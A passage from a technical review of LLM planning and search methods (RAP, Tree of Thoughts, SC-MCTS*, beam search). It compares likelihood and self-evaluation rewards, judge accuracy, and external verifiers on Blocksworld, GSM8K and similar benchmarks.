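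Adding the likelihood raised accuracy slightly with one round but lowered it with ten, from 44.7 to 42.3 per cent, or by seven problems. The drop in the last column was 14 problems. With 300 problems, each percentage has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the seven-problem drop alone is weak evidence. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the one in Blocksworld, where the likelihood helped far more than self-evaluation.

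Hao and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that the likelihood suits short, structured moves better than freely worded sub-questions, and that mistakes in arithmetic are easier to spot than bad Blocksworld moves. This is plausible, but the two ablations also differ in other ways. The mathematical planner already had agreement as a fairly good reward, and it had no program to check whether it had reached the right answer.

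In the full GSM8K results, RAP with ten rounds of search answered 48.6 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 29.4 per cent for a single chain of thought. A vote over ten chains of thought, which uses neither of the model's scores as a reward, achieved most of that gain, reaching 46.8 per cent. Combining the answers from RAP's rounds gave 51.6 per cent.

In PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, self-evaluation was RAP's only reward. RAP answered 94.2 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 89.8 per cent for a vote over twenty chains of thought. It gave a fully correct proof for 78.8 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for a single chain of thought. Hao and colleagues did not run RAP without self-evaluation on this test, so some of the gain may come from the search and from choosing each step from a list of given rules.

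### State tracking and the goal check

RAP keeps a description of the current state and uses it to list the legal moves and check the goal. These aids may account for much of its success in Blocksworld. In the LLM Reasoners paper, Hao and colleagues compared RAP with planners that keep only a list of the moves so far. All the planners used Llama 2 70B, and the search methods could explore up to ten plans per problem.

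| Planner | Scores | Tracks the state | Blocksworld solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Likelihood, implicitly | No | 5% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | Self-evaluation and likelihood | No | 9% |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | Self-evaluation and likelihood | No | 8% |
| RAP | Likelihood and goal progress | Yes | 51% |

Tree of Thoughts used both of the model's own scores and a search, but solved only 3 or 4 per cent more of the problems than chain-of-thought prompting did. Hao and colleagues attribute RAP's lead to its world model, since language models lose track of objects over long sequences of moves. This is probably a large part of the reason, because a score for a move is of little use if the model is wrong about where the blocks are.

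But RAP also had a different reward, including the bonus for reaching the goal, and a different search algorithm, so the comparison can't show how much state tracking alone contributed. PrOntoQA allows a rough check of the algorithm's effect, because RAP and Tree of Thoughts used the same two kinds of score there. RAP solved 59 per cent of the problems, compared with 52 for breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, 44 for depth-first and 58 for chain-of-thought. Its lead of 7 to 15 points over Tree of Thoughts is much smaller than its lead of more than 40 points in Blocksworld, which suggests that the algorithm was not the main reason for the Blocksworld gap. These results still can't separate the effect of state tracking from that of the goal bonus.

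An experiment could separate the effects of state tracking and the goal reward by giving Tree of Thoughts the current state, first without the goal reward and then with it. The earlier ablation comes closest to the first condition. With likelihood as the only reward, plus state tracking and a list of legal moves, it solved 46 per cent of problems, but it used a different model and probably shorter problems.

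### Beam search with both scores

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, tested the two scores without these aids. Their planner solves mathematical problems by having Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produce a short Python program one line at a time. It samples 16 candidates for each next line. The same model then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the line is correct. The score of a partial program is the product, over its lines, of

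p(line)^(1 − λ) × p(correct)^λ

With λ = 0 the score is pure likelihood, and with λ = 1 it is pure self-evaluation. Xie and colleagues normally set λ to 0.5. These are their results on GSM8K when the planner returns a single program:

| Score | Correct |
|---|---|
| No search | 72.0% |
| Self-evaluation only | 74.5% |
| Likelihood only | 77.1% |
| Both | 80.2% |

This comparison is cleaner than either of RAP's ablations because only the weight changes between the last three rows. It is also larger, with 1,319 problems and a standard error of a little over one point for each figure. Searching with either score did better than not searching, and searching with both did better still.

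The likelihood did better than self-evaluation here, although it had lowered RAP's accuracy on the same kind of problem. One likely reason is that a line such as "answer = mariah_yards + grandma_yards" leaves much less room for different wordings than a sub-question in English. If so, how well the likelihood works depends more on how the planner writes its steps than on the subject of the problem.

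Xie and colleagues also compared the scores of right and wrong solutions that the model had written without a search. Self-evaluation separated the two groups better than likelihood did, yet it guided the search less well when each score was used alone. One possible reason is that a search looks for high scores, so it tends to find the mistakes that the model scores highly. Xie and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution that read plausibly and received high self-evaluation scores. They also found that poor variable names could lower the score of a correct program.

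The separation was large in arithmetic but negligible in commonsense questions, and the planner likewise helped more in arithmetic. With Llama 2 13B and similar numbers of tokens, the planner answered 46.1 per cent of GSM8K correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for voting over independent solutions. On two commonsense tests it was 0.4 points behind voting. Codex's gains on GSM8K were larger for longer problems, at 5.5 points for those with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those with nine or more.

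However, the search uses far more tokens than voting. Codex needed about 27,700 tokens per problem to reach 80.2 per cent with the search, while a plain vote over several programs reached 80.4 per cent with 7,400. The search beat the plain vote only when Xie and colleagues also voted over its results, which gave 85.5 per cent and took 550,000 tokens.

### Putting scores on the same scale

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, criticise earlier planners, RAP among them, for adding rewards of very different sizes. Their own planner, SC-MCTS*, measures how each score is distributed over a sample of solutions, and then uses

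(score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that log-likelihoods average −6 with a standard deviation of 3, and log self-evaluation scores average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One move scores −5 and −0.4, and another scores −6 and −0.1. The plain sums are −5.4 and −6.1, so the first move wins because of its higher likelihood. After we rescale each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the first move totals 0.33 − 2 = −1.67 and the second totals 0 + 1 = 1, so the second wins because of its higher self-evaluation.

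This gives each score a similar influence, which is an improvement only if the scores are similarly useful. In RAP's Blocksworld ablation, self-evaluation did much worse than the likelihood, so equal influence may not be right.

When a score's values fall into separate clusters, Gao and colleagues rescale each cluster relative to its own mean. This step can reverse an order that was correct in the original scores. Suppose one cluster of log-likelihoods is centred on −4 and another on −10, both with a standard deviation of 1. A move at −5 is rescaled to −1 and a move at −9 to +1, so the less likely move gets the higher reward.

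SC-MCTS* uses a third score alongside likelihood and self-evaluation. At each token of a move, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the large model's predicted probabilities differ from those of a much smaller model, then averages the results. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which favours text that is more likely under a strong model than under a weak one. But the divergence can be high whether or not the large model prefers the move, and at the first token it is the same for every move because both models are given the same preceding text.

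Gao and colleagues tested the parts of the planner by adding them one after another, starting from a search whose rewards were pseudo-random numbers. They used the six-move Blocksworld problems, with solved examples of mixed lengths in the prompt.

| Planner | Solved |
|---|---|
| Random rewards | 55.9% |
| Adding divergence between the models | 62.5% |
| Adding likelihood | 67.8% |
| Adding self-evaluation | 70.4% |
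| Adding rescaling | 73.7% |
| Adding a better exploration weight | 78.9% |
| Adding a new way of passing rewards back | 80.9% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 152 problems, with likelihood adding eight solved problems and self-evaluation adding four. Each gain depends on the order of the rows, because a score adds less when others are already in place. Correlations between the three scores were below 0.15, so they were at least not duplicates.

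Changing the exploration weight, w in the UCT formula, let the search solve eight more problems, as many as adding the likelihood did. Gao and colleagues found that the usual value of 1 was too small relative to the log-likelihood rewards, so the bonus for untried actions had almost no effect and the search kept returning to the same paths.

The most surprising result is in the first row, where a search with random rewards solved more than half of the problems. RAP without any rewards solved 2 per cent. The search with random rewards used a stronger model, but that model solved only 34 per cent of these problems with chain-of-thought prompting. The better explanation is probably that the model proposes the moves in SC-MCTS*, while RAP starts from a list of all the legal ones. The model's probabilities then shape the search before any reward is applied. Gao and colleagues' table doesn't support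 their claim that the reward model almost entirely determines how well the search performs.

Of the 590 problems in this setting, SC-MCTS* with Llama 3.1 70B solved 58.6 per cent and RAP with the same model solved 57.0 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B solved 59.2 per cent by writing out its plans without a search. The experiments with the 70B model took about 450 hours of GPU time for RAP and 300 for SC-MCTS*, while those with the 405B model took about 75.

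### Blocksworld without these searches

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, adapted RAP to models whose log-probabilities are unavailable. They asked the model to rate each move in words, from "Impossible" to "Almost Certain", and converted the rating to a number. They meant this number to replace the move's likelihood, but asking the model to rate a move is closer in form to self-evaluation. A simulator tracked the state, and reaching the goal earned 100 points minus the cost of the plan.

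Their experiment compares models with and without the search and doesn't remove individual scores. It is still useful as a recent test of a RAP-style planner, since it uses Blocksworld problems with the same range of lengths as the earlier experiments. These are the percentages solved when there was no limit on a plan's cost:

| Planner | 2 moves | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
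| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 38 | 40 | 34 | 39 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 97 | 96 | 76 | 44 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 97 | 84 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The search helped GPT-4.1 greatly on short problems and hurt it badly on long ones. Gao and colleagues saw something similar with Llama 3.1 70B, where RAP solved 11 per cent of the twelve-move problems, compared with 22 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting. They suggest that a fixed limit of ten rounds may be too low for long plans. The number of possible plans grows with every move, so the scores must be right more often for the search to find a working plan in time.

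DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better without search. But when Zhang and Liu required the lowest-cost plan, it solved only 15 per cent of the four-move problems and 2 per cent of the six-move ones, while GPT-4.1 with the search solved 91 and 71 per cent. The search explicitly rewarded low cost, which helped it meet a requirement that the models mostly failed to meet alone.

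Newer models plan well even in harder domains. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems based on a recent planning competition and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best classical planner, a program built for such problems, solved 234. GPT-5 roughly matched the classical planners. Disguising the names of objects and actions lowered the models' scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still kept up with the best planners.

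*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) includes a disguised version of Blocksworld among its four sets of problems. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent across the four without help, but results varied between models, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a system that translated the problems into a formal planning language. Researchers now also study the quality of working plans, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines how close models' Blocksworld plans come to the best possible ones.

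RAP's 51 per cent with Llama 2 is therefore evidence of what the scores added to a weak planner, not of what language models can do in Blocksworld today. Small models can still fail. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on problems with three to twelve blocks, some of which needed about forty moves. The model solved none of them before further training, 29 per cent after training on correct plans, and 50 per cent after training that also included failed attempts and where to back up to. They observe that a plan can obey every rule for many steps while taking apart structure it will need later. Neither a list of legal moves nor a count of the goal conditions met so far will reliably catch that, so a planner for such problems still needs a score that takes later steps into account.

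## Whether judging a step is easier than proposing it

Self-evaluation could supply a score that looks ahead, because a planner can ask the model anything, including whether a move will help later on. The case for it rests on the idea that judging is easier than proposing. The usual argument has three parts:

- Checking a solution often takes less computation than finding one.
- Language models share this advantage, so they recognise good solutions more reliably than they produce them.
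- The advantage extends from finished solutions to single steps.

### Finished plans and single steps

For many puzzles, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. To check a completed Sudoku, a program only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, while nobody knows a comparably quick way to solve large grids. But checking isn't always easier. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia can't check a proposed answer either.

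A finished Blocksworld plan is easy to check. A program makes the moves in order, confirms that each one is legal, and compares the last state with the goal. Judging whether a single move brings the goal closer is harder, because that depends on the moves that come after it.

Suppose a judge could always tell whether a move belongs to a shortest plan. A planner could ask the judge about each legal move, make one that it approves, and repeat this until it reaches the goal. With three legal moves in each state, the planner would find a six-move plan with at most 18 questions and no search. Judging moves perfectly therefore can't be much easier than planning.

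In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Checking a finished expression takes three operations. After the first step, three numbers are left, and a judge may have to try up to 108 combinations before concluding that they can't make 24. After the second step, two numbers are left, with only six combinations to try. Early steps are therefore the hardest to judge, and mistakes in them waste the most search.

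A step's correctness, unlike its usefulness, usually doesn't depend on what follows. If a step states that 4 × 10 + 6 × 20 = 150, a judge only has to redo the sum. That is no easier than getting the sum right originally, but a simpler test can catch some errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of 4 × 28 + 15 = 127. The last digit has to be 7, so a judge can reject 138 without doing the full sum, although this test would miss the error in 137.

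Models seem to be poor at judgments that require looking ahead. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning problems in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution. The models had to reach the goal or declare it unachievable, and they recognised the unsolvable problems in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. This evidence is indirect because the study did not ask models to judge single steps, and at least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and dated. Still, a model that seldom notices an impossible goal probably won't reliably notice when a step has made the goal impossible.

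### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from judging its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap, in its simplest form, as

accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the judge keeps 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 60 per cent of the kept answers are right, compared with 40 per cent of all the answers, so the gap is 20 points. If the judge instead kept 30 right answers and 45 wrong ones, the gap would be zero, even though it had accepted three quarters of the right answers.

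Song and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, and sampled 128 answers to each question. In mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any way of judging the answers. Reasoning in writing before giving a score helped all the medium-sized and large models. The probability of the word "Correct", a self-evaluation score, was less dependable and sometimes failed to help models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

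The two ways of judging agreed only weakly, so combining them could help. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with the probability of "Correct", 2.8 with the written score, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

The table gives results for two other tasks, in percentages and percentage points. The models judged trivia answers by the probability they assigned to the word "Correct", and judged Sudoku solutions by reasoning in writing.

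| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia result is expected, since checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. The Sudoku result fits the argument less well. The four-by-four grids were very easy to check, yet only the largest model benefited. Keeping only the approved solutions nearly tripled that model's accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that models see a lot of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku. If so, an easy check helps only a model that has learned to do it.

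### GPT-4's verdicts on finished solutions

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) are more sceptical. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, they argue that if a language model mostly retrieves something close to what it has seen before, it should hardly matter how easy a problem is to check in theory.

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of several kinds. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. With self-critique, GPT-4 judged its own solution and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and an exact checking program picked out a correct answer if there was one. All figures are percentages.

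| Problem | Solved with one answer | With self-critique | With 15 answers and a program | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 40 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 68 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld and did harm in the other two domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so it usually discarded a correct colouring and went on to a worse one. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72 per cent of the time, but 76 per cent of the colourings were wrong, so rejecting them all would have been more accurate. The Blocksworld error rates need some caution, because they imply an overall accuracy of 82 per cent, while Stechly and colleagues report 72 per cent.

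The experiment tested GPT-4's written verdicts, not its token probabilities. A judge that rejects nearly everything might still give correct colourings a higher "Yes" probability than wrong ones, which is enough for some searches. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was bad at deciding when to stop, but not how well its probabilities would have ranked the candidates. Still, finished solutions should be the easiest case for a judge, and GPT-4 made many errors on them that a short program avoids.

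*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results, although with newer models, from October 2024. The prompt told the model to take each move in turn, look up its conditions, confirm that they held, and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent. Taking the majority of five verdicts each time raised it to 89.3 per cent, close to the 91.5 per cent the model reached when an exact program did the judging.

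Most of the gain depended on those instructions. On problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique with the full prompt raised the success rate from 56 to 80 per cent. A prompt that only asked the model to verify the plan using chain of thought raised it from 56.1 to 57.5 per cent.

So a model can take advantage of an easy check if the prompt breaks the check into operations the model performs reliably. These operations establish whether a plan is legal and reaches the goal, but not whether an early move was good. A planner like RAP also doesn't need the legality check, because it already has a program that lists the legal moves.

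### How errors add up over a plan

A judge that is usually right about single steps can still be wrong about most plans. If the judge ranks the right action first with a probability of 0.80 at each of six independent steps, a planner that always takes the top action finds the right plan 26 per cent of the time (0.80⁶). With a probability of 0.95 at each step, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time. Over twelve steps, these success rates fall to 7 and 54 per cent.

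The judge's errors are probably not independent, and the planner succeeds more often if they cluster in hard problems. Suppose the judge always ranks the right action first in half of the problems, and does so with 60 per cent probability at each step in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 80 per cent, but the planner now succeeds on 52 per cent of the problems. A wrong move in Blocksworld also may not make the plan fail, because the hand can undo it.

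Backtracking lets a planner recover from a wrong choice if it can detect that a finished plan doesn't work. Suppose this detection is always correct, and that the right action at each step is ranked first with probability 0.80 and second otherwise. The planner first tries the plan made of top-ranked actions, then plans that take the second-ranked action at one step, then plans that do so at two.

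| Second-ranked actions allowed | Plans to try | Chance that one is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 26% |
| Up to one | 7 | 66% |
| Up to two | 22 | 90% |

With 22 plans instead of one, the same ranking succeeds nine times out of ten rather than a quarter of the time. Much of this benefit disappears if the model also has to judge the finished plans. GPT-4 accepted 18.6 per cent of wrong Blocksworld plans. If its errors were independent, it would have an 87 per cent chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong plans, and a search that stopped at the first accepted plan would often return a wrong one.

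### How accurate a judge tree search needs

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) investigated how accurate a judge must be for tree search to be worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote programs for three tests. It wrote SQL database queries for Spider and Bird, and short Python programs to solve the word problems in GSM8K. Each program's score was the probability that the judge answered "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct.

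The paper compares three ways of using this score. Re-ranking has the model generate several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction has the model revise its best program over several rounds. Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time. To score an unfinished program, tree search has the model complete it in several ways and takes the highest score among the completions.

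Chen and colleagues could have saved time by scoring the unfinished programs directly, but in a preliminary study the models struggled to judge them. The paper gives no figures for this, but it is some evidence against the idea that an advantage in checking solutions extends to checking single steps.

The researchers simulated a judge so that they could control its accuracy. A program compared each candidate's result with the correct result to get a true score, s, between 0 and 1. At an accuracy setting of 0.8, the simulated judge returned s 80 per cent of the time and 1 − s otherwise.

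Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at accuracy settings up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect judge to beat re-ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate methods need a judge that is at least 90 per cent accurate. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it generates so many completions. With CodeLlama-13B as the judge, it took 296 seconds per problem on Bird, compared with 17 for re-ranking.

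The threshold may be high partly because the search takes the highest score among the completions. Suppose a wrong first line has five wrong completions, and the judge reverses each score with a probability of 0.2. The chance that at least one completion looks right is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With a probability of 0.1, it is 41 per cent. A search that averaged the scores would be less affected by a single wrong score, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for other kinds of tree search. Real judges also don't err at random. They can make the same mistake about many similar programs, and extra completions won't correct it.

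Chen and colleagues then measured real judges on pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The table shows how often the correct program scored higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With execution feedback, any program that failed to run scored zero, and the judge received the results of the rest.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B with feedback | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
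| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with feedback | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

CodeLlama-13B did no better than guessing when judging pairs of SQL queries on Bird. In half of the 50 misjudged pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, it had chosen a query that could not run. Feedback from running the code therefore helped greatly with queries. It helped much less in mathematics, probably because a program based on a misreading of a word problem usually still runs.

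These figures also somewhat overstate how well the judges would guide a search. A right candidate competing with four wrong ones has to win four comparisons to rank first. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning each one, and the comparisons were independent, it would rank first only 66 per cent of the time.

GPT-4-Turbo passed the 90 per cent mark on GSM8K, but it cost too much to use in the searches. With the judges that Chen and colleagues used, tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin. On Spider, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with feedback reached 67.0 per cent with re-ranking and 66.0 with tree search, while a perfect simulated judge reached 71.0 and 76.2. On each test, when re-ranking solved a problem and tree search did not, at least half of the failures came from the judge scoring a wrong program above a right one.

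### Newer models as judges

Judges have improved a great deal since then, but so have the models whose mistakes they have to find.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models judge solutions from nine tests, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. This is close to Song and colleagues' gap. Across 37 models, the gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model judged its own solutions.

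For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, the gain from judging their own solutions was close to zero, probably because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" occurred in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Asking a reasoning model to check a finished answer may therefore repeat work it has already done. This may not apply to a planner that asks for a one-token verdict on a step, because the model hasn't reasoned about the step yet, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

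Like Song and colleagues, they found larger gains in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than in tests of knowledge.

Even the strongest recent judges make many mistakes on hard material. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on olympiad-level proofs written by language models. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored between 76.6 and 87.7 per cent.

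The prompt also mattered a lot here, but in a different way than for Bohnet and colleagues. A strict prompt to check the proof step by step lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points, because it led models to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working through single steps may miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent gap. A Blocksworld plan has no such structure, since each move is either legal in the current state or not.

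The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument without marking the gap as an error. Varying the prompts reduced these errors. Qwen3.5-35B's score on one set of proofs rose from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent when it gave twelve verdicts using eight different prompts and a proof needed at least eight approvals to be accepted.

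Automated judges do better when they can compare a proof with a correct one. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a judge with a reference solution agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on whether a proof was acceptable in 48 of 50 cases. The judge in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), when given no reference solution or marking scheme, overrated poor proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a 0-to-7 scale. A planner has no reference solution, so its judgments will probably be too lenient in the same way.

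Kawada and Kellis give a reason to have a program, rather than the model, act on the verdict. They showed twelve models candidate answers, some of them wrong. The models could verify answers they could not generate, as the argument for self-evaluation predicts. But when a model had correctly rejected a candidate in a separate check, it often still adopted that candidate in its own answer. In logic problems this happened 93 to 100 per cent of the time. A search program that discards steps with a low "Yes" probability avoids this problem because it always acts on the verdict.

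### External verifiers

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a planner should leave the judging to an external verifier wherever one exists. Their results support this, since generating 15 unguided answers and checking them with a program worked better than self-critique on every kind of problem. Explaining the error to GPT-4 made a large difference only in Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent of the problems when the program only reported that a plan was wrong, and 87 per cent when it also identified the first mistake.

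A program that checks finished plans can't determine which unfinished plan to pursue. In *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, Shao, You and colleagues (2025) built a planner that learns this from the results of finished plans. One program filters out illegal steps. Another checks how fully each finished plan meets each condition of the goal, and passes the results back to every state along the path. For each condition, the best result from any plan through a state is recorded. The state's value is the lowest of these results, so doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another.

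Shao and colleagues compared this planner with Tree of Thoughts, which used self-evaluation. They also changed the target in the Game of 24 to 28 and 30. In the knapsack problem, the planner had to choose ten blocks with the highest possible total score while including certain colours. These are the percentages solved, counting only the best possible choice in the knapsack problem:

| Problem | DeepSeek-V3, self-evaluation | DeepSeek-V3, verifier | GPT-4o, self-evaluation | GPT-4o, verifier |
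|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 24 | 86 | 93 | 81 | 77 |
| Target 28 | 36 | 56 | 47 | 43 |
| Target 30 | 66 | 70 | 67 | 56 |
| Knapsack | 8 | 72 | not tested | not tested |

The drop from 24 to the other targets is doubtful evidence that self-evaluation is fragile. Shao and colleagues read it that way, with the fragility perhaps due to the many solutions to the original game on the web. But their own planner's success with DeepSeek-V3 also fell, from 93 per cent to 56 and 70 per cent, so the new problems may be harder, or the model may propose worse steps for them. With GPT-4o, self-evaluation did better than the verifier on all three targets.

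The knapsack result is much stronger evidence for the verifier. A program can add up scores and count colours exactly, while a model has to keep track of them through ten choices. Some of the gain may also come from training, because the new planner learned its values from practice problems that Tree of Thoughts did not use.

The main objection to external verifiers is that many tasks don't have one. Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an exact judge exists for most planning tasks of interest. For example, a program can check that a holiday plan stays within budget and that the trains connect, but not whether the travellers will enjoy it. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to rely on several partial checkers, each covering the criteria it can check.

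Chen and colleagues' execution feedback is a partial checker of this kind. It added 30 points to CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird, where many wrong queries failed to run, and 8 points in mathematics. Such a checker helps more when it can detect more of the planner's mistakes, but the model's own score is still needed to rank the steps that pass.

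## Whether the two scores make the same mistakes

A planner can rank steps using both of the model's scores, but adding the second helps only if it is wrong on different steps from the first. Suppose each score is right on 80 per cent of steps. Both are then wrong on 4 per cent of steps (0.20 × 0.20) if their errors are independent, and on 20 per cent if they are wrong on exactly the same steps. The middle column of this table shows a case between these two.

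| | Independent errors | Partly shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

The second score adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If their mistakes are independent, a planner can rely on the scores where they agree and focus its search on the steps where they differ. It still needs a way to settle those disagreements, because two equally accurate scores are each right in half of them.

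The overall correlation between two scores is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Two accurate scores correlate because both track the truth, and two noisy ones may hardly correlate at all. Gao and colleagues found correlations of less than 0.15 between rewards in Blocksworld, which shows that the scores differ, but not that one can be used to detect the other's mistakes.

### Familiarity or a different computation

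The self-evaluation score may depend on how familiar a step reads. If the model answers "Yes" to the kind of text it would have written, the score repeats what the log-probability already measures. Alternatively, asking whether a step is good may lead the model to do a different computation. With the finished step in the prompt, it can compare the step with the state and the goal, which it may not have done when predicting the text.

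The hypotheses make different predictions in the three-block problem, where yellow is on orange and the goal is to have orange on red. The right action is to unstack yellow, which looks odd because yellow isn't in the goal. "Pick up the red block" is wrong, but it is fluent because it is short and repeats a noun from the goal.

| Move | Intuition score | Self-evaluation, if it follows familiarity | Self-evaluation, if it computes something different |
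|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | High | High | Low |
| Odd but right | Low | Low | High |

The two scores can also share a mistake unrelated to familiarity. If the model incorrectly represents the orange block as having nothing on top of it, it may propose picking the block up and then approve the move even after careful checking, because both scores are computed from the same error.

### Probabilities and prompted judgements

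Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two kinds of score on the same items in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using three Flan-T5 models and three models of the GPT-3 family. They compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and separately asked the model which word was more likely to come next. For grammar, they compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the model whether each was a good sentence of English and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which amounts to self-evaluation applied to grammar.

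The direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the prompted judgements. In one exception, a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 60 per cent of the time by probability and 80 per cent when asked. The two measures agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

Prompted judgements of grammar were more accurate when the prompt included both sentences. If the same holds for plans, prompting the model about one move at a time loses some accuracy, but it avoids any bias towards the option listed first.

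In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using about a thousand sentence pairs and eight prompts. Most models judged grammar accurately by either method, but the methods often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If two methods were each right on 80 per cent of items, and the kappa between their right and wrong answers were 0.25, both would be wrong on 8 per cent of items, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent and 20 per cent if they were identical.

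Size mattered too. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate by probability, and larger ones were more accurate when asked.

Song, Mahowald and Hu also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities specifically. The answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better than they matched those of a near copy, such as the same model trained from a different random start. On the harder sentence pairs, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the familiarity hypothesis, in which the judge simply reports its own log-probability. A weaker form is still possible, because models with similar training might judge the same texts convincing.

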